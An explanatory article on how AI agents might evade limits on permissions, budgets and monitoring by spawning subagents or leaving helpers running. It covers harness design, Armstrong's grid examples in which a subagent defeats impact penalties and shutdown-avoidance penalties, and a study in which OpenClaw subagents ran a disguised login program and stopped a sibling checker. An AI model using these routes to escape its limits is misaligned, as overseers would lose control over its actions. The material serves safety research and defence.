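# Spawned subagents as a way around limits on individual AI agents

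## Agents, subagents and the limits placed on each of them

A subagent is an AI agent that another AI agent starts to do part of its work. Subagents are now a standard feature of coding tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. They matter for safety because many limits on AI agents apply to one agent at a time. Suppose a company lets an agent read a project's files but gives it no tool for changing them. The agent finds an error and asks a second agent, which has an editing tool, to correct it, and the second agent does. Neither agent has exceeded its own permissions, but the first has caused a change it had no permission to make.

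Whether anything has gone wrong depends on why the company withheld the tool. If it wanted all edits to pass through the second agent, the system has worked as designed. If it did not trust the first agent to decide what should change in those files, the restriction has failed.

### From a model to a running agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run on the computer. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back. The cycle repeats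 until a reply contains no tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests the contents of the source file and the test file. In the third round it requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. The model writes a short closing message, and the loop ends.

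Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The model can only ask to open a file or run a command, and the harness either carries out the request or blocks it. That makes the harness the natural place to enforce limits. When the harness blocks a request, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach is useful when a command fails for a technical reason, but it could also lead an agent to pass a blocked request to a subagent that can carry it out.

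Bolin defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model can use in one call, input and output together. The prompt grows with every tool result, so a long task can fill the window. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may omit a specific instruction from early on.

A model is the trained system, and an instance is one running copy of it with its own context and record. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation with each request rather than relying on the server to store earlier requests. Instances therefore differ mostly in their text and in the tools and settings that the harness attaches to them. Starting a second instance takes little more than starting a second conversation, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that each new session begins without the history of previous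 ones.

A model can have many instances. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the upper limit for a single Claude Code run as a thousand copies. An article in Understanding AI reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026, two months after hundreds of the company's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If a developer trains a model to refuse some kind of request, the training affects every copy, but a tool list or time limit that an operator attaches to one instance affects only that instance.

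### Why agents start other agents

Starting a subagent is not suspicious in itself. In March, Willison (2026) described the pattern as widely supported in coding agents. Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *ClawArena-Team* that companies increasingly deploy a language model as a manager that creates specialised subagents and delegates to them.

One reason to use subagents is to save time. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives the example of a code review in which three subagents can check style, security and test coverage at once, so the review takes as long as its slowest part instead of the sum of all three. Another reason is to save space in the parent's context window. A subagent can search dozens of files and return a paragraph, so the files' contents never enter the parent's context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page on the ideas behind the feature in Codex, describes two problems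 this avoids. "Context pollution" occurs when notes and logs bury the useful information, and "context rot" occurs when a model performs worse as its conversation fills with less relevant detail. The page also gives the example of a document several million tokens long, which Codex can split among subagents that return short findings.

Subagents can also serve as a safety measure. An operator who wants documentation reviewed can give the job to a subagent that has tools for reading and searching but not for editing, so the subagent cannot accidentally damage the files.

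Using subagents costs money because each one makes its own calls to the model, and the gains do not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Understanding AI cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 agents did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. This suggests that extra agents mostly save time. The same article mentions a contrary result from researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley, whose teams of agents outscored single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time, though on only a few tasks so far. Speed alone would still matter for time limits, because if an operator gives each agent two hours, a group can finish work in that time that one agent could not.

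### How a parent starts a child, and what comes back

An agent that starts another is the parent, and the agent it starts is the child. In Claude Code, the parent starts a child by calling a tool named Agent, much as it would call a tool to read a file. According to Anthropic, the only content the parent passes on is a text description of the task, included in the call. The child also receives its own system prompt (standing instructions that set its role), the definitions of its tools and, usually, the project's instruction file. It does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. The exception is a "fork", a child that starts with a copy of the conversation so far.

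An instruction can get lost between a parent agent and its subagent without any intent to evade it. If a user tells the parent in conversation to leave the billing code alone, an ordinary subagent will know this only if the parent repeats it in the task description. A rule in the project's instruction file is more likely to reach the subagent, but Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* notes that two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, skip that file to keep research fast and cheap. This probably does little harm, because neither has tools for writing or editing files.

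The parent receives only the child's final message. The files that the child opened, the commands it ran and the attempts it abandoned stay in the child's own context. The parent may shorten the message again in its answer to the user, who then reads a summary of a summary. This arrangement is common. ClickHouse's *Subagents*, the documentation of a database firm that also offers a tool for building agents, likewise describes a parent that sees the final answer and none of the steps. Claude Code keeps the child's transcript, the record of its reasoning, actions and tool results, in a separate file, and labels the child's messages with the identifier of the call that started it. Someone who wants to know what the child did can look it up in these records.

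Products differ on who decides to delegate. In Claude Code, the model decides when to start subagents and how many to start. Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks, according to OpenAI's setup guide, *Subagents*. A subagent may be able to start subagents of its own, within any limits the harness sets on depth and number. The first agent, its subagents, their subagents and so on form an agent tree.

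In some systems the parent also chooses what its subagents may do. Xiong and colleagues tested twelve models as parents, each managing a team through 41 simulated office tasks in law, medicine, engineering and other fields. The manager could read only text and open only some of the files, so it had to rely on subagents for the rest. It chose each subagent's instructions, underlying model, tools and accessible folders. One measure was the share of permitted files that each subagent actually opened. The best model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 49.2 per cent. This measure is strict, since a sensible manager may give a subagent access to a whole folder when the subagent turns out to need only two files in it. As in the opening example, subagents could reach files that the parent could not, but here this was harmless because the experiment's designers intended it.

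### Helpers other than subagents

A subagent is the easiest helper to track because the harness creates it, records its parent and keeps its transcript. An agent can also get work done in other ways that give the harness less information.

Most coding agents have a shell tool, which runs typed commands. Anthropic says Claude can do whatever the user could do from the command line. That includes starting an ordinary program that keeps running after the agent has finished, such as a web server or a script that checks a page every hour. The program need not contain a language model. Once it is running, it sends no tool requests, so the harness has nothing further to approve or block. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, can still limit which files and network connections the program can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers OpenAI's shell tool but not tools that users connect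 from outside, which must enforce their own limits.

An agent can also get help from another agent that already exists. Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, in which separate sessions share a task list and message one another. In ClickHouse's tool, the person who builds an agent can list other agents that it may call. The agent asking for help needs only a way to send a message. It does not choose the tools or permissions of the other agent, which a different person may have set up for a different purpose. The second agent in the opening example was a helper of this kind.

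The last possibility is a copy on another machine. An everyday example is a Claude Code cloud session, which runs on a server and continues after the user closes the laptop. According to Anthropic, such a session starts from a fresh copy of the project's code and does not read the user's personal settings folder, so a limit written only in that folder does not carry over. The provider or the user's organisation still operates the server, though, and the copy still runs inside a harness. Neither is necessarily true in what researchers call autonomous replication, where an agent obtains a computer by itself, sets up a working copy there and keeps it running without human help. Such a copy might run outside any harness that its developer controls.

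### Permissions, budgets and monitoring

A per-agent restriction is a limit that people define and enforce on one instance. Most concern what the instance may do, how many resources it may use, or who checks its actions.

Permissions determine what an instance may do. Claude Code's Explore subagent, for example, can search and read a codebase, but the harness denies it the tools for writing and editing files. Claude Code also has a general-purpose subagent with all tools. An instruction such as "do not edit these files" is weaker than a permission. Soldani distinguishes instructions, which only advise the model, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces. He considers confusing the two the most common cause of loss of control. Whether a subagent inherits its parent's permissions depends on the product and its settings.

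Budgets limit the tokens, money or time an instance may use. Codex can process a spreadsheet by starting one subagent for each row, and OpenAI gives each subagent 30 minutes by default. Because this limit applies to each subagent rather than to the whole job, the subagents for a 100-row spreadsheet may together use up to 50 hours of agent time.

Monitoring means that a person or program checks what an instance does, either as it acts or afterwards from its transcript. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classes as risky, for instance because the agent is going beyond the scope of its task. Anthropic removes tool results from what this reviewer sees, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence it directly. A monitor that follows one instance while another does part of the work may miss a step it would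 have flagged.

Can an agent escape limits on its own permissions, budget or monitoring by having a subagent do the work? Where it can, what should change in developers' tests for autonomous replication and in AI control, the design of safeguards meant to limit harm even from a model trying to cause it?

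## The original loophole: how a helper defeats an impact penalty

Researchers worked on this question before language-model agents existed, in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The designers supply a reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number, and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the total as high as possible. Anything the rule leaves out does not affect the total. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent rewarded for getting from one point to another quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path and the reward function does not include vases, the agent walks into it.

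No designer can list every vase. An impact penalty replaces the list with a general deduction, so that the agent loses reward in proportion to how much it changes the world or its own power. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step:

task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designers choose for comparison, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent banned from doing anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it cannot break the eggs. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

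*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives another reason: designers make mistakes and need to be able to correct them. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a badly written reward function, its designers can rewrite the function the same day, but the equipment stays broken. An agent that keeps many options open will probably keep open the ones its designers turn out to want.

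### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It works badly where the world changes on its own. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

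The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline creates a different bad incentive. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

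Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At every step, it compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is safe, the agent can do nothing without penalty, so it has no reason to put the vase back. An agent that does nothing therefore incurs no penalty, whatever else is happening in the world, and Armstrong's argument depends heavily on this.

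Comparing one step at a time misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts. A model predicts what would happen over the following steps if the agent did nothing further, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two predictions.

### The attainable-utility penalty

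Designers also need a way to measure the distance between two states. Turner and colleagues measure it by what the agent would be able to achieve. They give the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, which stand for other goals it might have had. Their penalty is:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The vertical bars give the size of each difference regardless of direction, and Σᵢ adds these sizes across all the auxiliary goals.

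Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so future reward counts for less than immediate reward. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that the agent could collect in eight turns is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

The agent then maximises its main reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing this turn. Dividing by it keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result. The weight λ loosely expresses how strongly the designers suspect that R is wrong. If they set it too high, the agent stops being useful. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the run and reduced every auxiliary ability to zero, and the resulting penalty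 was larger than the reward for the goal.

Penalising gains in an agent's abilities, as well as losses, discourages it from evading shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, its abilities are about to fall to zero. Hiding would keep them above that level, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

The formula measures what the agent could do, which can differ widely from what will happen. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for each turn the agent stays on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two turns. With a discount of 0.9, staying on forever is worth 10. The agent's measured ability is 10 if it disables the switch now and still 9 if it waits a turn, because it could disable the switch on the next turn. The penalty is the difference, 1, although the agent's actual choice is between 10 and nothing. Turner and colleagues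 pointed out this weakness themselves and proposed using a model to look further ahead.

With that extension, the method worked well in their tests on small grids. The auxiliary goals did not need to resemble anything the designers cared about. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. But the agents in these tests could only move in one of four directions or do nothing, so none of them could have built a helper.

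### Armstrong's grid

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered an agent that can build a helper. The agent is a robot on a grid, with the parts of a second robot lying beside it. It earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto a blue button in the east. A red button defines the penalty. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto the red button, so the agent's measured ability depends on how quickly it could get that button pressed.

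At the start, the agent is eight turns from the red button. With a discount of 0.9 (Armstrong doesn't specify a number), its ability is 0.43. If the agent does nothing, this world stays the same, so 0.43 is also the inaction baseline. Suppose for now that the penalty counts only gains in ability, and that the designers have given it a heavy weight.

A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine turns, but it runs right past the red one. When the agent is one step from the red button, its ability rises to 0.9, which is 0.47 above the baseline. To avoid the penalty for this increase, the agent must take a winding corridor that keeps it at least eight squares from the red button until it has passed through a one-way door. That route takes 28 turns, so a reward of 1 at the end is worth only 0.05 now, compared with 0.39 by the short corridor.

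So the agent builds the second robot and sends it down the short corridor. If building takes five turns, the robot presses the blue button on turn 14 and the reward is 0.23, more than four times what the agent could earn by walking round. Building incurs no penalty itself, and it gives a higher reward than walking round as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The subagent passes within one step of the red button, as the agent would have. But the formula measures how soon the agent could get the button pressed, and the agent has not moved. The table gives the values before weighting.

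| Situation | Agent's measured ability | Penalty for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the start, no subagent | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent one step from the red button | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Agent at the start, independent subagent one step from the red button | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent at the start, obedient subagent one step from the red button | 0.90 | 0.47 |

As the last row shows, the agent has to give up some of its control over the subagent to keep the penalty at zero. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed in one turn, which would increase the agent's ability.

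Building the subagent must also leave the agent's measured ability unchanged. Armstrong has the agent assemble the robot without legs, fix its program, and only then attach the legs, so that it never has a mobile robot it can still reprogram. The program makes the subagent wait until it can see that the agent is not heading for the red button, then pursue the blue one. The formula defines the agent's ability by how quickly it would reach the red button if it went there as fast as it could. The subagent would stand still in that case, so the agent would still need eight turns. Because the agent never actually goes for the red button, the subagent is free to move.

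With the inaction baseline, the only remaining restriction is that the subagent must not press the red button itself. Armstrong shows this with a version of the grid in which the red button blocks the short corridor and the agent starts seven turns away. If the subagent were going to walk over the button, the agent could get it pressed by waiting. The agent's measured ability to get the button pressed would rise from 0.48 to 1 as the subagent approached, and the agent would incur a penalty for the increase. The agent therefore sends the subagent the long way round. The original rule was that the agent must not become more able to press the red button, but now the rule only stops the two robots from pressing it.

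With the basic stepwise baseline, even this restriction disappears. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing forever. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, and the two are now identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

Armstrong's earlier *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) gives an example that represents power better than a red button does. In this grid, any robot that reaches one of several glowing squares permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere, and only a robot that can teleport can reach the red button. The agent starts two moves from a glowing square. A heavy penalty makes it zigzag along a very long corridor to the blue button, always staying exactly two moves from the nearest glowing square. If it can build a subagent, it stays where it is while the subagent walks to a glowing square and teleports onto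 the blue button. The penalty was meant to stop a robot from becoming that powerful, but the subagent does so and the agent incurs no penalty.

### Which penalties a helper defeats

Armstrong compared three ways of measuring impact. "Twenty billion questions", from his own earlier work, uses a very long list of facts about the world and penalises the agent for changes in them. Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, takes every possible state of the world and averages how much harder it has become for the agent to reach. It counts only losses:

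(1/N) Σₓ max(reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from the actual state, 0)

N is the number of possible states, and x ranges over them. Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is in and lower for states further away. Attainable utility, as above, counts gains and losses in the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals.

None of the three penalties reliably prevents the agent from building a subagent. Building one changes few facts about the world at first and makes no state unreachable. It can increase the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so the attainable utility penalty is the hardest to satisfy, but the grid shows that a careful agent can still satisfy it. Whether the subagent is then useful depends on the baseline. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a subagent defeats all three penalties with the stepwise baseline,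 because the agent can fall back on doing nothing.

The results differ with the inaction baseline. Twenty billion questions still works when the agent creates a subagent, because a broken vase is a change in the world whoever broke it. Relative reachability also still works, but Armstrong judges that a subagent "mainly" neutralises attainable utility.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent? | Defeated with the stepwise baseline? | Defeated with the inaction baseline? |
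|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Relative reachability and attainable utility both refer to what one particular agent can do, but only one of them fails with the inaction baseline. Armstrong attributes this difference to whether the penalty forbids the agent from losing abilities or from gaining them.

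Two robots that cooperate fully can do at least as much as one of them can while the other follows a fixed program. So if a penalty makes the agent preserve an ability, the pair has it too, even if the penalty doesn't mention subagents. But if a penalty requires the agent never to have an ability, the agent can comply while the pair has it. In the grid, the agent's ability stays at 0.43, while the pair could reach 0.9 if both robots wanted the red button pressed.

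A rule that the agent must keep an ability constant forbids both gaining and losing that ability, but only the ban on losing it holds. Together, the agent and its helper can become more able than the rule was meant to allow. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card that lets you get more at any time.

The penalty on losses does have some effect. In one version of the grid, the agent starts 15 turns from the red button, which gives it an ability of 0.21, and it has to give its own legs to the subagent. If the subagent is independent, the agent can no longer get the button pressed and is penalised for the loss. It can avoid this penalty by building a subagent that obeys orders. A penalty on gains instead favours a subagent the agent does not control. If the baseline is eight turns, an agent facing both penalties can build a subagent that would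 press the red button on request but take exactly eight turns to do it.

The main worry about a very capable agent is that it will gain too much power, and a subagent defeats the half of the rule meant to prevent this. Armstrong remarks that it would have been better if a subagent defeated the other half instead.

Armstrong shows that such subagents are possible in worlds he designed for the purpose. A real penalty might use thousands of auxiliary goals, and the subagent would have to leave the agent's ability to pursue each of them roughly unchanged. Armstrong answers that a capable subagent could satisfy many constraints at once and need not reduce the penalty to zero. Anything useful the agent does will incur some penalty, so using a subagent only has to incur a smaller one than the alternatives. This is plausible for a highly intelligent agent, but nobody has demonstrated it outside toy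 examples.

### Krakovna's reply: building the subagent has a price

Krakovna answered that the penalty applies when the agent creates the subagent. Inaction rollouts compare a future in which the agent builds the subagent and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing at all. The subagent's later actions appear only in the first future. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives reward for reaching any state except the one just before the subagent existed. The world would stay in that state and yield no reward without a subagent, but the subagent changes the world and makes the reward available, so the agent incurs a penalty.

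The exchange continues in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Armstrong objected that this proposal requires a general definition of a subagent, which he called an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Krakovna replied that it requires only a way to recognise the starting state. She seems to be right on this narrow point, since her comparison never has to classify anything as a subagent.

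Armstrong's other objection was that the penalty for building the subagent has to be larger than the penalty for whatever else the agent might usefully do. Building a subagent that controls events very precisely might carry the smallest penalty of all the options. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters, but she had wanted to show only that building a subagent does not avoid the penalty altogether.

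Krakovna also took up Armstrong's point that an agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing in effect exchanges the stepwise baseline for the inaction baseline for the rest of the run. She added that this can be worth a penalty, because the stepwise baseline with rollouts has its own flaw. For example, when an agent drives a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any bend would mean a crash. Each turn of the wheel therefore makes a large difference compared with inaction, and the agent is penalized every time. The inaction baseline does not penalize these turns. On Krakovna's account, the subagent exploits a flaw in the stepwise baseline that designers need to fix anyway.

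The change of baseline comes from the rollouts. Armstrong found that if the rollouts assume the agent does nothing, and it does nothing, the subagent cannot tell the imagined future from the real one and has to behave the same way in both. If the rollouts assume some other behaviour, the subagent can tell them apart and escapes entirely. But even with the resulting inaction baseline, a subagent still defeats a penalty on gaining power. Krakovna's reply therefore deals with the worst case, in which the subagent faces no restriction, but it does not stop the subagent from standing next to the red button.

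### Why nobody can simply add the subagent's abilities

An obvious remedy is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty as well as the agent's, but this requires defining a subagent and its abilities. The agent need not build anything that looks like an agent. Armstrong observes that it could set a boulder rolling towards the blue button. To measure the boulder's ability to reach the red button, someone would have to say what it means for the boulder to "decide" to go south instead. A simple robot that can only go straight ahead raises the same problem, because its program fixes its path just as the laws of physics fix the boulder's, and neither has any choices to measure.

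A broader rule that counted what anyone in the world can do would penalize the agent when people became more capable, so the agent could avoid the penalty by holding them back. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post said the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish humans from subagents. The same reader argued that who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase depends on many things, including his age. On this view, a simple formula will never be enough, and a good penalty would have to specify in detail who is responsible for whom. Turner disagreed, saying that responsibility is a distraction and that a simple concept of impact exists.

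### Turner's reply: penalise the agent's power to reach its own goal

In a comment on the teleporter example, Turner nevertheless called the loophole the main open challenge in impact measurement and promised partial solutions. He then proposed one that removes the auxiliary goals. He reasoned that an agent gains power in order to achieve its own goal, so designers should penalise increases in its ability to achieve that goal. In Armstrong's grid, the subagent limits the agent's ability to press the red button, which hardly hinders the agent because it does not care about the red button. Limiting its ability to get the blue button pressed would hinder it much more.

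His revised penalty is:

λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the agent's expected future reward from its main goal if it pursues that goal as well as it can, and Q(s, ∅) is the expected reward if it does nothing for one turn first. The numerator leaves out immediate reward so that the agent isn't penalized for doing its job well, and it ignores losses so that the agent is free to choose a modest plan. The denominator is the expected reward the agent loses by pausing for a turn. Turner divided by this because even a small gain may matter a great deal when an agent is already very powerful.

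Armstrong found a way round this version too, using timing. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a subagent. It programs the subagent to hold itself and the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, and to start work immediately if it is finished a turn late. Useful work then begins at the same moment whether the agent keeps building or pauses for a turn. The penalty measures the difference between these two choices, and here there is none. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing, and the penalty disappears as before.

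Turner accepted that his formula did not solve this. He took the failure as some, but not strong, evidence that the problem was harder than earlier ones, and still expected the cause to be a flawed design choice, probably the definition of inaction. He argued that critics had often declared his approach unworkable because of problems that turned out to be fixable. That is a reason not to give up on impact penalties, but it does not show how to define inaction.

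The problem may extend beyond subagents. Armstrong concluded that if a penalty depends on what an agent could do in future, the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that disabled its ability to turn while walking could go straight past the red button without incurring the penalty, because it could no longer turn and step on the button. Building a subagent is a particularly flexible way to impose such restrictions. In the extreme case Armstrong describes, the agent sits inside a much more powerful subagent that has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

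### Agents that settle for enough

Designers have also tried to make agents safer by making them less ambitious. One such agent is a satisficer, which is content once its expected score reaches some level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, which is content when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. A maximiser would go on to make as many as it could. Armstrong argues that a satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximiser or turning itself into one, because a maximiser with the same goal would very probably reach the target, and the satisficer's goal does not penalise the millions of surplus paperclips. This argument is weaker than the one about impact penalties, in which the agent does better by building a subagent, because a satisficer may be equally content to make ten paperclips by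 hand. Armstrong later wrote that the real fault is that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, since its designers have specified what score is enough but not how to choose among the ways of reaching it.

### What the loophole requires

Without its formulas, Armstrong's argument depends on four conditions:

1. The limit names one agent.
2. That agent can get another to act.
3. The other's acts are not charged to the first agent.
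4. The first agent gains by the arrangement.

The second "agent" doesn't have to be an agent in the usual sense, since a boulder can fill the role. Each condition is necessary, and some of the examples above lack one. Twenty billion questions with the inaction baseline does not refer to any particular agent, so a vase broken by the subagent is penalized as much as any other. The robots in Turner's experiments could not build anything, including a subagent. A subagent that obeys every shout raises the agent's own measured ability, so the agent is penalized for what the subagent might do. If the subagent took 20 turns to build, the agent would do better to walk than to build it.

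Designers can therefore try to close the loophole at four points. Theoretical work on impact penalties has mostly tried to close it by penalizing the agent for what its subagent does, and the lack of a definition causes the most trouble for this approach.

### How language-model agents differ

The agent in the grid maximises a sum that includes the penalty, so finding a route with a smaller penalty is part of pursuing its goal. Limits on language-model agents mostly come from outside the goal. A harness that withholds an editing tool does not change what the agent is trying to do, and the agent may not know about the limit until it meets it. Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as the goal of the system trained on it, because reward shapes a system's behaviour during training and may not become something the system pursues. There is thus no proof that a language-model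 agent will look for a helper whenever one would be useful, and only observation can show how often it does.

A limit on an agent's tools is in one respect easier to evade than the impact penalty. Armstrong's agent has to give up control of its subagent, because the formula counts whatever the agent could order it to do. A tool list covers only the tools the agent itself has, so a parent without an editing tool can give exact instructions for every edit to a child that has one, and the parent's own list stays the same. The parent doesn't need a program that behaves differently in real and imagined futures.

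Prevention is easier in another respect when a harness starts the subagent on the parent's behalf. The designers of an impact penalty need a formula that covers any subagent the agent might invent, even a boulder. A harness can already identify each subagent it starts and that subagent's parent. The operator can therefore give the subagent the same limits as its parent, or count its spending as the parent's, without defining subagents in general. This doesn't help with subagents the harness can't identify, such as a script that an agent leaves running on a computer. Much like the boulder, the script makes no choices to measure and continues after the agent has stopped.

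The helper is also different. Armstrong's robot builds its subagent from parts and programs it to serve the robot exactly, while a language-model agent usually gets another instance of an existing model, often the same one. Willison describes coding agents whose subagents act as code reviewers, test runners or debuggers, but these roles do not change the model's training. A subagent will therefore tend to refuse whatever the developer trained the model to refuse, and the parent agent can only use words to persuade it. But if the parent is inclined to get round a restriction, a subagent running the same model may share that inclination and need little persuading.

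Finally, starting a subagent usually leaves a record. Nobody in the grid can notice the agent assembling a robot, and the penalty depends only on the agent's measured ability. But an operator who reads both the parent and child transcripts of a language-model agent can see what the child is doing and stop it, even if no automatic limit has applied.

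## Permissions: what a spawned agent is allowed to do

An operator who withholds a tool from an agent also has to decide whether that agent's subagents may use it. Often nobody decides this deliberately, so the harness's default behavior determines whether they get the tool.

### Where a restriction can disappear

When a parent agent asks for a subagent, the harness checks whether the parent is allowed to start one. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the standard toolset for coding includes the tool that starts subagents, but the toolsets for messaging and minimal access do not. An agent without this tool cannot get around a limit by starting a subagent through the harness.

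A Claude Code operator can list the kinds of subagent that a session's main agent may start, such as "worker" and "researcher". According to Anthropic, the harness ignores such a list in a subagent's definition. A subagent that is allowed to start its own subagents can therefore choose any kind that no other rule blocks.

Next, the child receives its tools, the step at which a restriction on the parent is most easily lost. If the harness takes the child's tools from a description of the child's role, it may never check the parent's list. An operator who removes the editing tool from the parent's list leaves the "editor" role's list unchanged, so a child spawned in that role can still edit.

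The child may also receive credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to outside services. In Claude Code, a child can share its parent's existing connection to such a service. The service accepts a valid key and usually cannot identify which agent is using it. An agent with a key that allows deleting records can delete them, even if the operator thinks that agent only reads records.

Finally, the child receives its context, which usually leaves out rules that exist only in the parent's conversation. Copying the whole conversation to the child includes those rules, but also any hostile instructions that the parent has picked up from an email or a web page.

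### A formal model of the agent tree

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) turns these steps into a formal model. Every agent except the main one has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree. Each agent has a role, such as planning or retrieval, and a set of capabilities. Capabilities are powers over other agents and over communication, such as starting or stopping a child, giving it a task and talking to the user. Tools and outside services are a separate category, called resources, which depend on the agent's role.

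The model sets three conditions for a secure system:

- An agent may stop another agent only if it is that agent's parent or the main agent.
- A child may see only the part of its parent's memory that its settings allow, which may be all of it, a selection or nothing.
- A child may use only the resources that its role allows.

In symbols, the last condition is:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here b is the child, ρ(b) is its role, τ(ρ(b)) is the set of resources allowed for that role, and ⊆ means everything in the left set is also in the right set.

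This condition requires only that a child stay within its role, even if its parent has fewer permissions. A parent that can only read files could therefore start a child in the role of editor and have it edit a file. The system would still satisfy the condition, because the child's role allows it to use the editing tool. Limits on roles stop a joke-writing subagent from running programs, but they do not by themselves stop a parent from using a child to get around its own limits.

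### What the study found in three frameworks

Cai and colleagues used the model to examine OpenClaw and two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. They ran their demonstrations on OpenClaw, in an isolated container with mostly default settings. The one important change was turning on command-line access.

To test whether a subagent's tools matched its role, the researchers started a subagent for an unrelated purpose, then told it to run a disguised program and set the program to start at every login. The subagent did both, and OpenClaw neither blocked the actions nor asked for confirmation. By default, OpenClaw gave subagents every tool except those for listing, reading, messaging and starting sessions.

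In another demonstration, this one about memory, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a subagent to tell jokes about history, without mentioning the file to the subagent. When they sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file, including text they had added after the subagent started. The subagent had received the rule along with the parent's conversation. It had also received the parent's login profiles, which OpenClaw adds to a subagent's own as a fallback.

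The researchers also had the main agent start two subagents to track the price of Bitcoin. One reported the price every half hour, and the other updated it every ten seconds. When the researchers told the reporting subagent to stop the updating one, it did, even though it hadn't started that subagent. A hijacked subagent could likewise stop a sibling whose job is to check its work.

The other two frameworks had fewer of these weaknesses:

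| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child can receive the parent's whole conversation | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing limits the child's tools to its role | Yes | Yes, but the user must confirm some commands | Yes |
| Child can stop a sibling | Yes | No | No |

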